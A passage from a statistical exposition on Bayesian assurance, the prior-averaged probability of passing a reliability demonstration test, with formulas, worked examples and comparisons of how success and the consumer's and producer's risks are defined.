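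There is little evidence on whether setting goals this way makes programmes more successful. In *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems*, Bell, Avery and Wells compared programmes that had based their reliability goals on the confidence and power of an operational test with programmes that had not. The required reliability was demonstrated by 8 of the 14 programmes that had set goals this way and 6 of the 10 that had not. With so few programmes, the comparison could easily miss a real benefit. Calculating a goal also does not by itself make a system more reliable, and some respondents said that programmes had drawn up their plans for improving reliability only after DOT&E asked to see them.

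### Which failure rate to assume

All these pass probabilities depend on an assumed failure rate, and DOT&E concedes that in practice nobody knows exactly how reliable a system is. A developer who hopes for an average of 33 hours between failures could easily end up with 25 or 40. In the 300-hour test with 11 failures allowed, a system that averages 25 hours has a 46% chance of passing, and one that averages 40 hours has a 92% chance.

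Developers often use their goal as the assumed failure rate, and goals can be unrealistic. Avery and colleagues describe a tactical vehicle that was required to travel 6,600 miles between mission-ending failures, although the vehicle it was to replace had achieved only about 1,200. The programme eventually reduced the requirement to 2,400 miles. A planner who had assumed that the new vehicle would exceed 6,600 miles could have calculated a high chance of passing, even though nobody knew how to build such a vehicle.

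Results from development tests are a better guide, but they tend to be too optimistic. The National Research Council attributes this partly to highly trained operators, scripted events and the absence of enemy countermeasures. The 10% reduction in Schmieder's example is meant to correct for this, but it is also an assumption. Earlier results are still informative. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 13 of the 15 programmes that met their reliability criteria for entering operational testing later demonstrated the required reliability, compared with none of the 7 that missed the criteria.

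Such evidence can narrow the range of likely failure rates without reducing it to one value. A developer who considers 25 hours and 40 hours equally likely would need to average the chances of passing at those two values rather than quote the 79% that applies at 33 hours.

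## Assurance: the chance of passing when the failure rate is uncertain

A system that averages 25 hours between failures has a 46% chance of passing the 300-hour test, and one that averages 40 hours has a 92% chance. If a developer considers the two averages equally likely, the chance of passing is the mean of these chances, 69%, which is the assurance of the test. It is ten percentage points lower than the 79% chance for a system that averages 33 hours, although 33 is close to midway between 25 and 40.

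Most developers would consider a whole range of failure rates possible. The design prior describes this uncertainty with a probability density f(p) over the true failure probability p. The assurance of a plan (n, c) is the pass probability at each value of p, weighted by this density and added up:

assurance = ∫ P(at most c failures in n trials, given p) · f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Assurance is a single number for a given test plan and design prior, whereas the pass probability depends on an assumed failure rate. Two developers with different beliefs about the failure rate will therefore calculate different assurances for the same test.

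### From clinical trials to reliability tests

Statisticians developed assurance for clinical trials, where a drug company must decide how many patients to recruit before it knows how well the drug works. Ren and Oakley (2013), in *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, trace the method to Spiegelhalter and Freedman (1986), who averaged the power of a trial over a prior for the treatment effect. O'Hagan and Stevens (2001) applied the idea to trials that measure both the cost and the effectiveness of a treatment, and introduced the name "assurance".

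O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, extended the theory to two-sided tests and to equivalence trials, which aim to show that two treatments work about equally well. They argued that planners should often choose the sample size to reach a desired assurance instead of a desired power, because power is a poor guide to the chance of success when the true effect is uncertain. O'Hagan (2003), in *Bayesian sample size calculations*, objected more bluntly that a planner who calculates power has to pretend to know the true effect.

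The terminology never settled, and Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials*, found twelve names for the same quantity. One of them, "strength", dates from a 1982 paper by Crook and Good on contingency tables. They also note that Spiegelhalter and Freedman themselves proposed counting a trial as successful only if its positive result was correct, whereas assurance includes every positive result.

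Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Assurance for sample size determination in binomial reliability demonstration testing*, applied assurance to products that either work or fail on demand. Their longer paper, a 2019 preprint published in *Technometrics* in 2021, added products that have to keep running. They describe it as the first use of assurance to choose a sample size outside medicine.

But reliability engineers had already defined the quantity. *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure* (Waller and Martz, 1977) covers components of nuclear reactor safety systems, and its list of symbols includes the "unconditional probability of passing" a test that allows no failures. The procedure uses the same prior to calculate this probability and to help decide whether the component is reliable enough. Wilson and Farrow separate the two tasks, so a developer can use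 optimistic beliefs to forecast the result without asking the buyer to accept them.

### Formulas for trials and hours

The integral has an exact solution if the design prior is a beta distribution. With parameters a and b, its density is

f(p) = pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

where B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average failure probability under this prior is a/(a + b).

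Multiplying the density by the binomial probability of y failures gives an expression of the same form, with a + y in place of a and b + n − y in place of b. Its integral is therefore another beta function. Adding up the failure counts that pass gives

assurance = Σ C(n, y) · B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b), summed over y = 0, 1, …, c

This is a sum of beta-binomial probabilities, which many statistics programs can calculate directly. Grundler, Dazer and Bertsche (2022) use the same formula in *Efficient Reliability Demonstration using the Probability of Test Success and Bayes Theorem*. They call the result "probability of test success", but this time they average over a prior, so it is assurance. They take the prior from an earlier test. If k of m units failed in that test, a is k + 1 and b is m − k.

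The formula becomes very simple when a = 1 and the plan allows no failures. A developer with this prior gives the first trial a chance of b/(b + 1) of succeeding. Each success makes the developer more confident and raises b by 1, so the chance for the second trial is (b + 1)/(b + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

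assurance = b / (b + n)

If the plan allows c failures, the formula for a = 1 is

assurance = 1 − [n/(b + n)] · [(n − 1)/(b + n − 1)] · … · [(n − c)/(b + n − c)]

For tests measured in hours, the gamma distribution plays the part of the beta distribution. Its density for the failure rate λ is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ · exp(−bλ). Waller and Martz interpret a as the number of failures in an imaginary earlier test and b as the length of that test in hours. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over this prior gives

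assurance = Σ [Γ(a + r) / (Γ(a) · r!)] · [b/(b + T)]ᵃ · [T/(b + T)]ʳ, summed over r = 0, 1, …, c

where T is the length of the planned test and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For a test that allows no failures, only the term [b/(b + T)]ᵃ remains.

Waller and Martz give an example of such a prior, in which an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a component's failure rate is below one per 10 million hours and a 5% chance that it is above one per 100,000 hours. The gamma distribution that fits these beliefs has a = 0.84 and b of about 267,000 hours. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure per 100,000 hours. The engineer is then 95% sure that the component meets it. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, the components must run for a total of about 300,000 hours without a failure. The assurance of this test is (267,000/567,000)^0.84,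 or about 53%.

### A developer who is 99.3% sure

The gap between 95% and 53% is not unusual. For the requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 100 uses, a developer's design prior might be a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 499, which has a mean of one failure in 500 uses. Starting from a uniform prior and observing 498 uses without a failure gives the same distribution.

The probability that the system meets the requirement is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or 99.3%. Yet the assurance of the test with 299 uses and no failures allowed is 499/(499 + 299), or only 63%. Dividing the prior into ranges shows where the rest goes:

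| True failure probability | Prior probability | Average chance of passing | Contribution to assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 88% | 34.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 | 24% | 65% | 15.5% |
| 1 in 500 to 1 in 200 | 29% | 40% | 11.5% |
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 | 8% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Above 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 3% | 0.02% |

The developer puts a 36% probability on the failure rate being between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. A system in that range meets the requirement but has only about a 35% chance of passing. To pass 90% of the time, a system has to fail less than once in about 2,800 uses, which is about 28 times better than required. The developer considers this only 16% likely. The 99.3% is the probability that the system meets the requirement, but passing a zero-failure test depends much more on how far the system exceeds it.

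A longer test that allows some failures needs less margin. Assurance rises to 76% with 473 uses and one failure allowed, and to 83% with 628 uses and two failures allowed. To reach 90%, the developer needs 1,049 uses, about three and a half times as many as in the shortest test, with five failures allowed.

The developer could instead collect more evidence before the formal test. For the 299-use test to have 80% assurance, b has to be 1,196. For 90%, it has to be 2,691, which means nearly 2,700 earlier uses without a failure. A failure during those earlier uses would lower the assurance.

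An easier test would also raise assurance, but it would prove less. A test of 30 uses with no failures allowed has an assurance of 499/529, or 94%, but a pass shows with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 9.5% of uses. It gives just 26% confidence that the failure rate is below the actual limit of 1 in 100. Assurance is therefore useful for comparing tests that meet the same standard of proof. Ren and Oakley explain that in clinical trials someone else, such as a regulator, sets the criteria for success, and the assurance calculation only estimates the chance of meeting them.

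### Why a few more trials can lower assurance

Assurance does not rise steadily with the number of trials. For the developer with b = 499, plans that demonstrate the requirement at 95% confidence have these values:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 63% |
| 472 | 0 | 51% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 627 | 1 | 69% |
| 628 | 2 | 83% |
| 772 | 2 | 78% |
| 773 | 3 | 86% |

From 299 to 472 trials, the plan cannot allow a failure without falling below 95% confidence, so each extra trial lowers assurance. At 473 trials the plan can allow one failure, and assurance jumps by 25 percentage points before it begins to fall again. Wilson and Farrow found the same sawtooth pattern in their graphs. The jumps become smaller as the test grows, because one more allowed failure makes less difference to a plan that already allows several.

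A developer with a budget for 450 trials should therefore stop at 299 if 95% confidence is enough. Running all 450 would lower assurance from 63% to 53%. The additional 151 trials would raise the confidence level to almost 99%, which is useful only to a developer who has to show more than 95%.

A planner who sets a minimum assurance can fall below it by adding trials. This developer has at least a 75% chance of passing with 473 to 499 trials, or with 628 or more, but not with 500 to 627. A program that finds the smallest suitable number will correctly return 473, but a planner who then rounds it up to 550 to be safe will lower the chance of passing to below 75%.

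### The upper limit on assurance

A developer can raise power as close to 100% as desired by testing for long enough, provided that the assumed failure rate is below the limit. This is not true of assurance. Let q be the probability, under the design prior, that the system meets the requirement. At best, a system that meets the requirement always passes. A system that does not meet it passes with probability 1 − C at most, where C is the confidence level. Assurance therefore cannot exceed

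q + (1 − C)(1 − q)

The limit hardly affects the developer who is 99.3% sure, since in that case it is 99.4%. It matters much more to the engineer who considered a system equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 50. At 95% confidence, this engineer's assurance cannot exceed 52.5%. The 299-use test gives 37%, and a test of 628 uses with two failures allowed gives 49%. An even longer test would barely raise the chance of passing, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the system is poor.

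As the test becomes very long, assurance approaches q. The observed proportion of failures approaches the true failure probability, and the proportion that the plan allows approaches the requirement, so almost every system that meets the requirement passes and almost every other system fails. Ren and Oakley conclude that planners cannot "beat the prior".

Assurance can be higher than q in a shorter test, however, because some unacceptable systems pass. For the buyer who received 1% good systems and 99% that narrowly missed the requirement, q was 1% but assurance was 5.6%. The upper limit on assurance there is just under 6%.

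O'Hagan gives a medical example of this limit. A company wants to show that a new treatment is more cost-effective than the existing one, as measured by net benefit, the monetary value of the improvement in health minus the additional cost. A conventional calculation with an assumed net benefit of £2,800 gave 762 patients in each treatment group for 70% power. O'Hagan replaced the single value with a design prior. Its average, £6,800, was considerably more optimistic, but the uncertainty was so large that it left a 22.6% chance that the treatment was not cost-effective. The trial therefore needed 1,048 patients in each group for 70% assurance. Assurance could not exceed 77.4%, so no number of patients would have been enough to reach the customary 80%.

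For this reason, Kunzmann and colleagues argue against applying the usual power targets to unconditional probabilities of success. If the prior probability of a worthwhile effect is 68.3%, they would scale an 80% target down to about 55%, counting only successes where the effect is worthwhile.

Assurance can also approach its limit slowly as the test gets longer. In Wilson and Farrow's generator example, q is 80%, but a test of 10,000 trials has an assurance of only 76.8%. This is because systems that barely meet the requirement often don't pass the test. To demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, a test of 10,000 uses can allow about 83 failures. A system that fails 9 times in 1,000 uses meets the requirement, but it would fail about 90 times in the test on average and have only about a one in four chance of passing. Planners need roughly four times as many trials to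 halve the range of acceptable failure rates at which a system is unlikely to pass.

Only a better system, favourable new evidence or an easier requirement can raise the limit. In their 2018 paper, Wilson and Farrow required the generator to be 97.5% reliable, which was also the average reliability in their design prior. They could not get assurance above about 50%. The 80% limit in the later paper comes from the same prior with a requirement of 96%.

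### Assurance and the average failure rate

It is tempting to skip the integral and calculate the pass probability at the average failure rate of the design prior. For the developer with b = 499, that average is 1 in 500. The result can be too low or too high:

| Plan | Pass probability at 1 in 500 | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures allowed | 55% | 63% |
| 473 trials, one allowed | 76% | 76% |
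| 628 trials, two allowed | 87% | 83% |

The direction of the error depends on how the operating characteristic curve bends. Suppose the failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000, so the average is again 1 in 500. In the zero-failure test, the chance of passing is 74% at the lower probability and 41% at the higher one, compared with 55% at the average. The possible gain of 19 percentage points is larger than the possible loss of 14, so uncertainty raises the chance of passing to 57%. With two failures allowed in 628 trials, the chances are 97% and 71%, compared with 87% at the average. The possible gain is now smaller than the possible loss, so uncertainty lowers the chance of passing to 84%.

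The curve for a zero-failure test keeps getting less steep as the failure probability rises, so by Jensen's inequality, assurance can never be lower than the pass probability at the prior's average failure probability. If the plan allows failures, the curve starts almost flat, because a very good system nearly always passes, and then steepens before it levels off. In the 628-trial plan, it is steepest at a failure probability of about 1 in 314. The developer's average of 1 in 500 and most of the prior lie below that point, where the curve is still getting steeper.

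Grundler and colleagues report that accounting for uncertainty in the prior knowledge generally lowers the estimated chance of success. That fits the plan with two allowed failures but seems to contradict the zero-failure result. Part of the explanation is that the comparison depends on which single failure rate the planner starts from. The median of the developer's prior is about 1 in 720, lower than the average because the prior has a long tail of high failure rates. At the median, the zero-failure test has a 66% chance of passing, slightly above the assurance of 63%.

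They also propose a cautious rule for when a supplier states a reliability but not how many units it tested. The planner treats the stated figure as the median and works out how many failure-free trials would have produced it. For a stated reliability of 99.8%, this is ln(0.5)/ln(0.998), or about 346 trials. The 299-use test then has an assurance of 346/(346 + 299), or 54%. Taking the supplier's figure as exact would have given 55%, so the correction is small here, but it would be larger for plans that allow failures.

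### Estimating assurance by simulation

The formulas work only for certain combinations of prior and test. If the prior is not a beta distribution but the test still counts failures, planners can draw many failure probabilities from the prior, calculate the pass probability at each and take the average. They need a fuller simulation when the result of the test is more complicated than a count, for example when engineers record how long each unit lasts. It has the following steps:

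1. Draw a failure rate, or a set of lifetime parameters, from the design prior.
2. Simulate the results of a test of the planned size for a system with those values.
3. Analyse the simulated results in the same way as real ones, and record whether the system passes.
4. Repeat these steps many times. The proportion of passes is an estimate of assurance.
5. Do the same for other sample sizes, and fit a smooth curve through the estimates.

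With 10,000 simulated tests, an estimate near 63% will usually be within one percentage point of the true assurance. Running that many is easy if each analysis is quick, but a Bayesian analysis without a formula may need thousands of random draws from the posterior distribution to decide whether a single simulated test passed. These draws usually come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the possible parameter values step by step. If each analysis takes 10,000 draws, 10,000 simulated tests take 100 million draws for each sample size.

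Wilson and Farrow reduce the computation by simulating only a few tests at each of many sample sizes and fitting a smooth curve to the results. Each estimate is rough, but the curve combines information from neighbouring sizes. The curve can only rise with sample size, which is reasonable for lifetime data because every additional unit provides more information. Such a curve would be wrong for a test that counts failures, because it would smooth out the sawtooth pattern and overstate the assurance of some plans.

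Another way to save time is to make each analysis faster. In *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance*, Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared MCMC with integrated nested Laplace approximations, a method that calculates an approximate posterior directly instead of sampling from it. They studied medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. They recommend the approximation, which was much faster on large data sets and about as accurate, for trials with yes-or-no outcomes and for trials that measure a continuous outcome in more than 500 patients. They recommend MCMC for smaller trials with continuous outcomes. These recommendations come from one type of medical trial, so reliability engineers would need to check them for their own models.

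Grundler and colleagues use a different simulation when the prior knowledge consists of failure times from an earlier test. They first fit a lifetime distribution to those times and simulate a new sample of the same size from it. They then fit a distribution to the new sample, which gives slightly different parameters, and simulate the planned test from that distribution. They repeat the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and the variation in the parameters represents the uncertainty from testing a limited number of units. The method requires at least some earlier failures. If all the earlier units survived, the data give information about reliability up to that point, but not enough to predict when units will fail in a test run until they do.

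### Planning a test of pressure vessels

Wilson and Farrow applied simulation to pressure vessels wrapped in Kevlar fibre. The target was a median life of at least 4,000 hours at a stress of 25 megapascals. Testing at this stress would take too long, so they planned an accelerated test at 27 and 29 megapascals. Engineers need a model of how stress affects lifetime to interpret such a test.

The model used the Weibull distribution, in which the probability that a vessel survives for t hours is exp[−(ρt)^β]. The failure rate is constant if β is 1 and rises as vessels age if β is greater than 1. The parameter ρ sets the time scale, and log ρ depends on the stress. The median life is (ln 2)^(1/β)/ρ.

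Wilson and Farrow had failure times for 87 earlier vessels, made with fibre from eight spools. The median life was 5,194 hours at 25.5 megapascals, 543 hours at 27.6 and 55 hours at 29.7. Each stress increase of about 8% cut the median life to roughly a tenth. The model also allowed for differences between spools, because a new batch of vessels might use better or worse fibre than the earlier ones.

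For the design prior, they combined these data with judgements that engineering experts might plausibly have given. This gave a probability of about 89% that the new vessels met the target. The criterion for passing started from a separate, much more sceptical probability of 10%, which the test results had to raise to at least 95%. Because this criterion is Bayesian, it does not guarantee that unacceptable vessels pass at most 5% of the time, so the exact upper limit given earlier does not apply. In a very large test, assurance would still approach 89%.

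To estimate assurance, they chose 60 sample sizes and simulated 20 tests at each, 1,200 in total. With only 20 tests, a single estimate near 80% can easily be off by 10 percentage points, so they needed the smooth curve. On that curve, a test divided equally between the two stresses needs 32 vessels for 80% assurance. With slightly fewer than 60 vessels, assurance exceeds 85%, already close to the limit.

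Dividing the vessels unequally between the two stresses could reduce the number needed from 32 to 22. Wilson and Farrow estimated the assurance of every combination of 1 to 20 vessels at each stress, and the smallest test with at least 80% assurance had 20 vessels at 27 megapascals and 2 at 29. Testing more vessels at 27 megapascals probably helps because that stress is closer to the one in the requirement, so the result depends less on the model of how stress affects lifetime. Adding three vessels at the higher stress would raise assurance from 80.2% to 81.9%, though differences this small are uncertain in a simulation.

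The best plan used the largest number of vessels considered at the lower stress, so a wider search might have found an even better one. Its advantage is mainly that it needs 22 vessels instead of 32. It would probably take at least as long as the 32-vessel test, because it puts four more vessels at the lower stress, where they last longer. Judging from the earlier data, half of the vessels would still be intact after about 1,000 hours at 27 megapascals, compared with about 120 hours at 29.

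## Correct passes, wrong passes and wrong failures

Assurance includes every way of passing a test, even a lucky pass by a system that misses the requirement. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that a new system is good and fails once in 1,000 uses. Otherwise it is poor and fails once in 50. The requirement is fewer than 1 failure in 100 uses, and the test consists of 299 uses with no failures allowed. If 10,000 systems fitted this description, the results would be about as follows:

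| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good systems | 5,932 | 2,068 | 8,000 |
| Poor systems | 5 | 1,995 | 2,000 |
| Total | 5,937 | 4,063 | 10,000 |

The assurance is 59%. Nearly every system that passes is good, but so are 51% of the systems that fail.

### Splitting assurance in two

Let q be the probability, under the design prior, that the system meets the requirement. Let G be the average chance that a system which meets it will pass, and B the average chance that a system which misses it will pass. Then

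assurance = qG + (1 − q)B

The term qG is the probability of a correct pass, and (1 − q)B is the probability of a wrong pass. In the example, these probabilities are 0.8 × 0.741 = 59.3% and 0.2 × 0.0024 = 0.05%. If the prior is continuous over the failure probability, qG is the part of the assurance integral from 0 to the limit p₀, and (1 − q)B is the part from p₀ to 1.

Critics object to counting a wrong pass as a success. Kunzmann and colleagues find it strange that medical statisticians include false positives in the probability of success when they take great care to limit them. Kunzmann and colleagues also report that most papers on the subject do not define success explicitly. In a reliability test, a wrong pass leaves the buyer with a system that fails too often, and the developer may have to repair or replace it.

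The objection often makes little difference to the numbers. At 95% confidence, wrong passes can add at most 0.05 × (1 − q) to assurance, which is one percentage point in the example. Kunzmann and colleagues calculated this contribution for a range of priors and found it negligible unless the prior was concentrated just on the wrong side of the limit. This was the case for the buyer whose suppliers nearly all narrowly missed the requirement, where wrong passes made up 4.9 of the 5.6 percentage points of assurance.

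Wrong passes also matter more when the standard of proof is low. In *On the Limiting Behavior of the "Probability of Claiming Superiority"*, Eaton, Muirhead and Soaita (2013) compared G with assurance divided by q, using the example of a drug trial for restless legs syndrome. The two would be equal if there were no wrong passes. When success required a posterior probability of 97.5% that the drug worked, they saw no difference at any sample size. When it required only 80%, a trial with 20 patients gave 79% for G and 82% for assurance divided by q.

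The gap can be much wider if a system has to do more than barely meet the requirement to count as a success. Kunzmann and colleagues count a trial as successful only if the drug's true effect is large enough to matter to patients. A developer could similarly count only passes by systems that reach the design goal. For the developer who was 99.3% sure of meeting the requirement, assurance was 63%, but the probability of passing with a system that fails less than once in 500 uses was 50%.

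### Four definitions of success

Spiegelhalter and Freedman counted only correct passes, while O'Hagan and colleagues count all passes. Other statisticians prefer G, the chance of passing given that the system is good. De Santis, Gubbiotti and Mariani (2025), in *Rethinking Probability of Success as Bayes Utility*, propose the probability that the test gives the correct verdict, whether that is a pass for a good system or a failure for a poor one. The four definitions give these results for the 299-use test:

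| What counts as success | Formula | Value in the example | Value as the test grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass by a good system | qG | 59.3% | 80% |
| A pass, given that the system is good | G | 74.1% | 100% |
| Any pass (assurance) | qG + (1 − q)B | 59.4% | 80% |
| A correct verdict | qG + (1 − q)(1 − B) | 79.3% | 100% |

In the last column, the number of allowed failures rises with the length of the test so that the confidence level stays at 95%. G then approaches 1 and B approaches 0, so assurance and the probability of a correct pass both approach q. Eaton and colleagues proved that assurance also approaches q, and G approaches 1, for tests with a Bayesian pass criterion. Their result for assurance normally requires a prior that puts no probability on the exact limit.

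These limits restrict which targets a planner can set. In the example, the maximum assurance at 95% confidence is about 80%, so no test can reach 90%. A test of 473 uses with one failure allowed gives at least a 90% chance that a good system passes, and at least a 90% chance of a correct verdict. If the target is 75%, the shortest test has 299 uses when the target applies to the chance of a correct verdict, 473 when it applies to the chance that a good system passes, and 628 when it applies to assurance. De Santis and colleagues present smaller samples as an advantage of their definition when the prior gives an appreciable chance that a treatment does not work.

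But the shorter test is no more informative than before. It reaches the target only because rejecting a poor system now counts as a success. Its 79.3% chance of a correct verdict is slightly worse than the 80% a buyer would get by accepting every system without testing, because the definition counts rejecting a good system and accepting a poor one as equally bad. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry and mention that planners could weight the two errors differently. Their definition also treats a failed demonstration test as a verdict that the system is bad, when failure usually means that the developer has not proved the claim.

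Kunzmann and colleagues think the right definition depends on who is using it. A drug company that cares only about getting a product to market might want the probability of any pass. A regulator, or a company worried about having to withdraw the product later, would be more interested in the probability of a correct pass. A developer who is paid when the system passes is in much the same position as the first company, at least until the system enters service.

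Planners can choose the length of a test by using G with the customary targets of 80% or 90%, because G does not depend on how likely the system is to be good. Eaton and colleagues also prefer G for this purpose. Kunzmann and colleagues illustrate the alternative, which is to set a target for the probability of a correct positive result. In their example, a treatment has a 51% chance of a worthwhile effect. A 50% probability of a correct positive result would then require a trial with G above 98%, which would expose a very large number of patients to a treatment that has an almost even chance of not being worthwhile.

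G cannot replace assurance when a developer is deciding whether to enter a test. A developer who quoted the 74% in the example would leave out the one-in-five chance that the system is poor.

### Classical, average and posterior risks

The two kinds of wrong result are the basis of the consumer's and producer's risks, which engineers define in three ways. The classical risks assume particular failure rates. The average risks take the mean over all unacceptable or all good systems, weighted by the prior. The posterior risks start from the test result and give the probability that it is wrong. For the 299-use test they are:

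| Version | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5%: a system exactly at the limit passes | 26%: a system that fails once in 1,000 uses does not pass |
| Average | 0.24%: an unacceptable system passes | 26%: a good system does not pass |
| Posterior | 0.08%: a system that passed is unacceptable | 51%: a system that did not pass is good |

The average consumer's risk, B, is never higher than the classical risk for the same limit, because systems beyond the limit are less likely to pass than a system exactly at it. B is so low here because the prior assumes that a poor system fails once in 50 uses. If poor systems failed once in 90 uses, B would be 3.5%. A developer could therefore make B look small by assuming that any unacceptable system would be very bad, but the classical risk would still be 5%.

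The posterior risks follow from Bayes' theorem. A wrong pass has probability (1 − q)B, and any pass has a probability equal to the assurance. Similarly, a good system fails the test with probability q(1 − G), and the probability of any failed test is 1 minus the assurance. Dividing gives

posterior consumer's risk = (1 − q)B / assurance

posterior producer's risk = q(1 − G) / (1 − assurance)

In the example, these ratios are 0.0005/0.594 and 0.207/0.406. Wilson and Farrow write the same ratios as integrals over the prior. They use a stricter reliability level for the producer's risk than for the consumer's, so systems with reliability between the two levels count towards neither risk.

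Medical statisticians use the same quantities under other names. In *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026) call the posterior consumer's risk the "probability of incorrect decision" and the posterior producer's risk the "false omission rate". They warn that assurance, which they call Bayesian power, measures how likely a trial is to succeed, not how reliable that success would be. They also report that the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2026 stressed the difference between the probability of incorrect decision and the conventional error rate, the chance that an ineffective drug wins approval.

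Reliability engineers had drawn this distinction decades earlier. *"Bayesian" Reliability Tests Made Practical* (Coppola, 1981), a US Air Force report, gives the extreme case of a manufacturer that makes only poor units. Every accepted unit is then poor, however low the classical consumer's risk is. Coppola recommends different risks for different purchases. A buyer of thousands of units, such as the Air Force with its aircraft radios, should limit the posterior consumer's risk, since this is the share of accepted units that will be poor. The mass producer should look at the share of all units that are rejected, which is 1 minus the assurance. For a buyer of only one or a few units, Coppola prefers the average consumer's risk. That last recommendation is hard to accept if the buyer has a prior, because someone who has just accepted a single radar needs to know the probability that it is poor,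 and the posterior risk is that probability.

A sampling plan can meet an official standard and still leave a high posterior risk. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) examines ISO 2859-2, an international standard for using a sample to decide whether to accept an isolated batch of goods. The paper assumes that inspection destroys the sampled items, so it assesses only the remaining items. It gives every possible number of defective items the same prior probability. Under these assumptions, the standard's plans for batches of 55 to 500 items leave more than a 10% risk that the rest of an accepted batch is of bad quality.

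### Good systems that fail

Three numbers in the example are easy to confuse. Good systems that fail the test make up 21% of all systems, 26% of good systems and 51% of systems that fail. Someone deciding what to do after a failed test needs the 51%. It is so high because good systems outnumber poor ones four to one, and a zero-failure test rejects about a quarter of the good ones.

When more of the systems are good to begin with, a larger share of those that fail the test are good. If half the systems were good, 21% of those that failed would be good, and if 95% were good, 83% would be. The developer who was 99.3% sure of meeting the requirement would still be 98% sure after a failed test.

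The number of failures in the test contains more information than the bare result. Wilson and Farrow point out that testers would normally know this number and could calculate the risks from it. Using the 80/20 prior, the probability that a system is good after 299 uses is:

| Failures in 299 uses | Result | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 99.9% |
| 1 | Fail | 98% |
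| 2 | Fail | 75% |
| 3 | Fail | 13% |
| 4 | Fail | 0.7% |

About 44% of the failed tests involve exactly one failure. That result should raise the developer's confidence that the system is good above the 80% it was before the test. A good system has a 22% chance of failing exactly once in 299 uses, compared with 1.5% for a poor system, which would typically fail about six times.

The system has still failed the demonstration. One failure in 299 uses gives about 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but the plan required 95%. The 98% depends on a prior that rules out failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. If the prior also allowed for systems that narrowly miss the requirement, one failure would be much weaker evidence that the system was good.

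Repeated tests make wrong failures more common. Coppola considers a manufacturer that must pass four tests during production, each with a 10% risk of rejecting good equipment. If the equipment stays good throughout, the chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Coppola proposes using earlier results as prior information, so that later tests become easier while quality stays high and stricter if it declines.

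### Raising assurance by weakening the test

The developer in the 80/20 example could raise assurance from 59% to 83% by testing for only 50 uses, again with no failures allowed. But poor systems would then pass 36% of the time, and about 9% of the systems that passed would be poor. The extreme case is to accept every system without a test, which guarantees a pass:

| | No test, accept all | 50 uses, no failures allowed | 299 uses, no failures allowed | 628 uses, two allowed |
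|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 100% | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Probability of a correct pass | 80% | 76% | 59% | 78% |
| Probability of a correct verdict | 80% | 89% | 79% | 98% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 20% | 9% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Share of failures that are wrong | – | 23% | 51% | 9% |

Leaving out the wrong passes does not solve this problem. Shortening the test from 299 uses to 50 also raises the probability of a correct pass, from 59% to 76%, because good systems have fewer opportunities to fail. Even the probability of a correct verdict is higher in the shorter test. Among tests that allow no failures, it peaks at 90% with 84 uses, but passing that test gives only 57% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

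The 9% risk after a 50-use test is low largely because the prior probability that the system was poor was only 20%. The test alone gives about 40% confidence, since a system exactly at the limit would pass 60% of the time. A buyer less optimistic than the developer would have little reason to be satisfied, because if only half the systems were good, 28% of those that passed would be poor.

A planner can avoid weakening the test by first setting a limit on the consumer's risk and then comparing only the plans that meet it. Zheng and colleagues do this for autonomous vehicles, keeping the posterior consumer's risk at or below 8.6%. The shortest plan they consider lasts 200 vehicle-days and allows no disengagements. It has about a 25% chance of a pass and a posterior producer's risk of about 31%. The longest lasts 2,833 vehicle-days and allows 50 disengagements. It has over a 90% chance of a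 pass and a posterior producer's risk below 2%, but requires about 14 times as much driving.

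## Whose prior beliefs enter the planning and the verdict

Suppose a buyer will accept a system once there is at least a 95% probability that it fails less than once in 100 uses. A developer whose prior is a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 499 already puts that probability at 99.3%. If this prior decided the verdict, the system would pass without a test. Even if it failed on its first use, the probability would be 96%. A buyer with a uniform prior would need to see 298 uses without a failure.

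The developer and the buyer can reasonably hold different prior beliefs about a product's reliability. The developer may have years of experience with the design, while the buyer may have no way to check that experience and knows that the developer benefits if the product passes the test.

### The case for two priors

Wilson and Farrow use the developer's beliefs only to forecast the test result. The developer bears the risk of a failed test, so the developer supplies the design prior, which determines the assurance. The verdict comes from an ordinary confidence calculation or from an analysis prior that the buyer accepts. Wilson and Farrow consider it controversial to base the verdict on the developer's beliefs, because the decision may affect several groups.

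The developer in the example would estimate a 63% chance of completing the buyer's 298 uses without a failure. If the developer is too optimistic, the true chance is lower, but the buyer's protection against a bad system stays the same.

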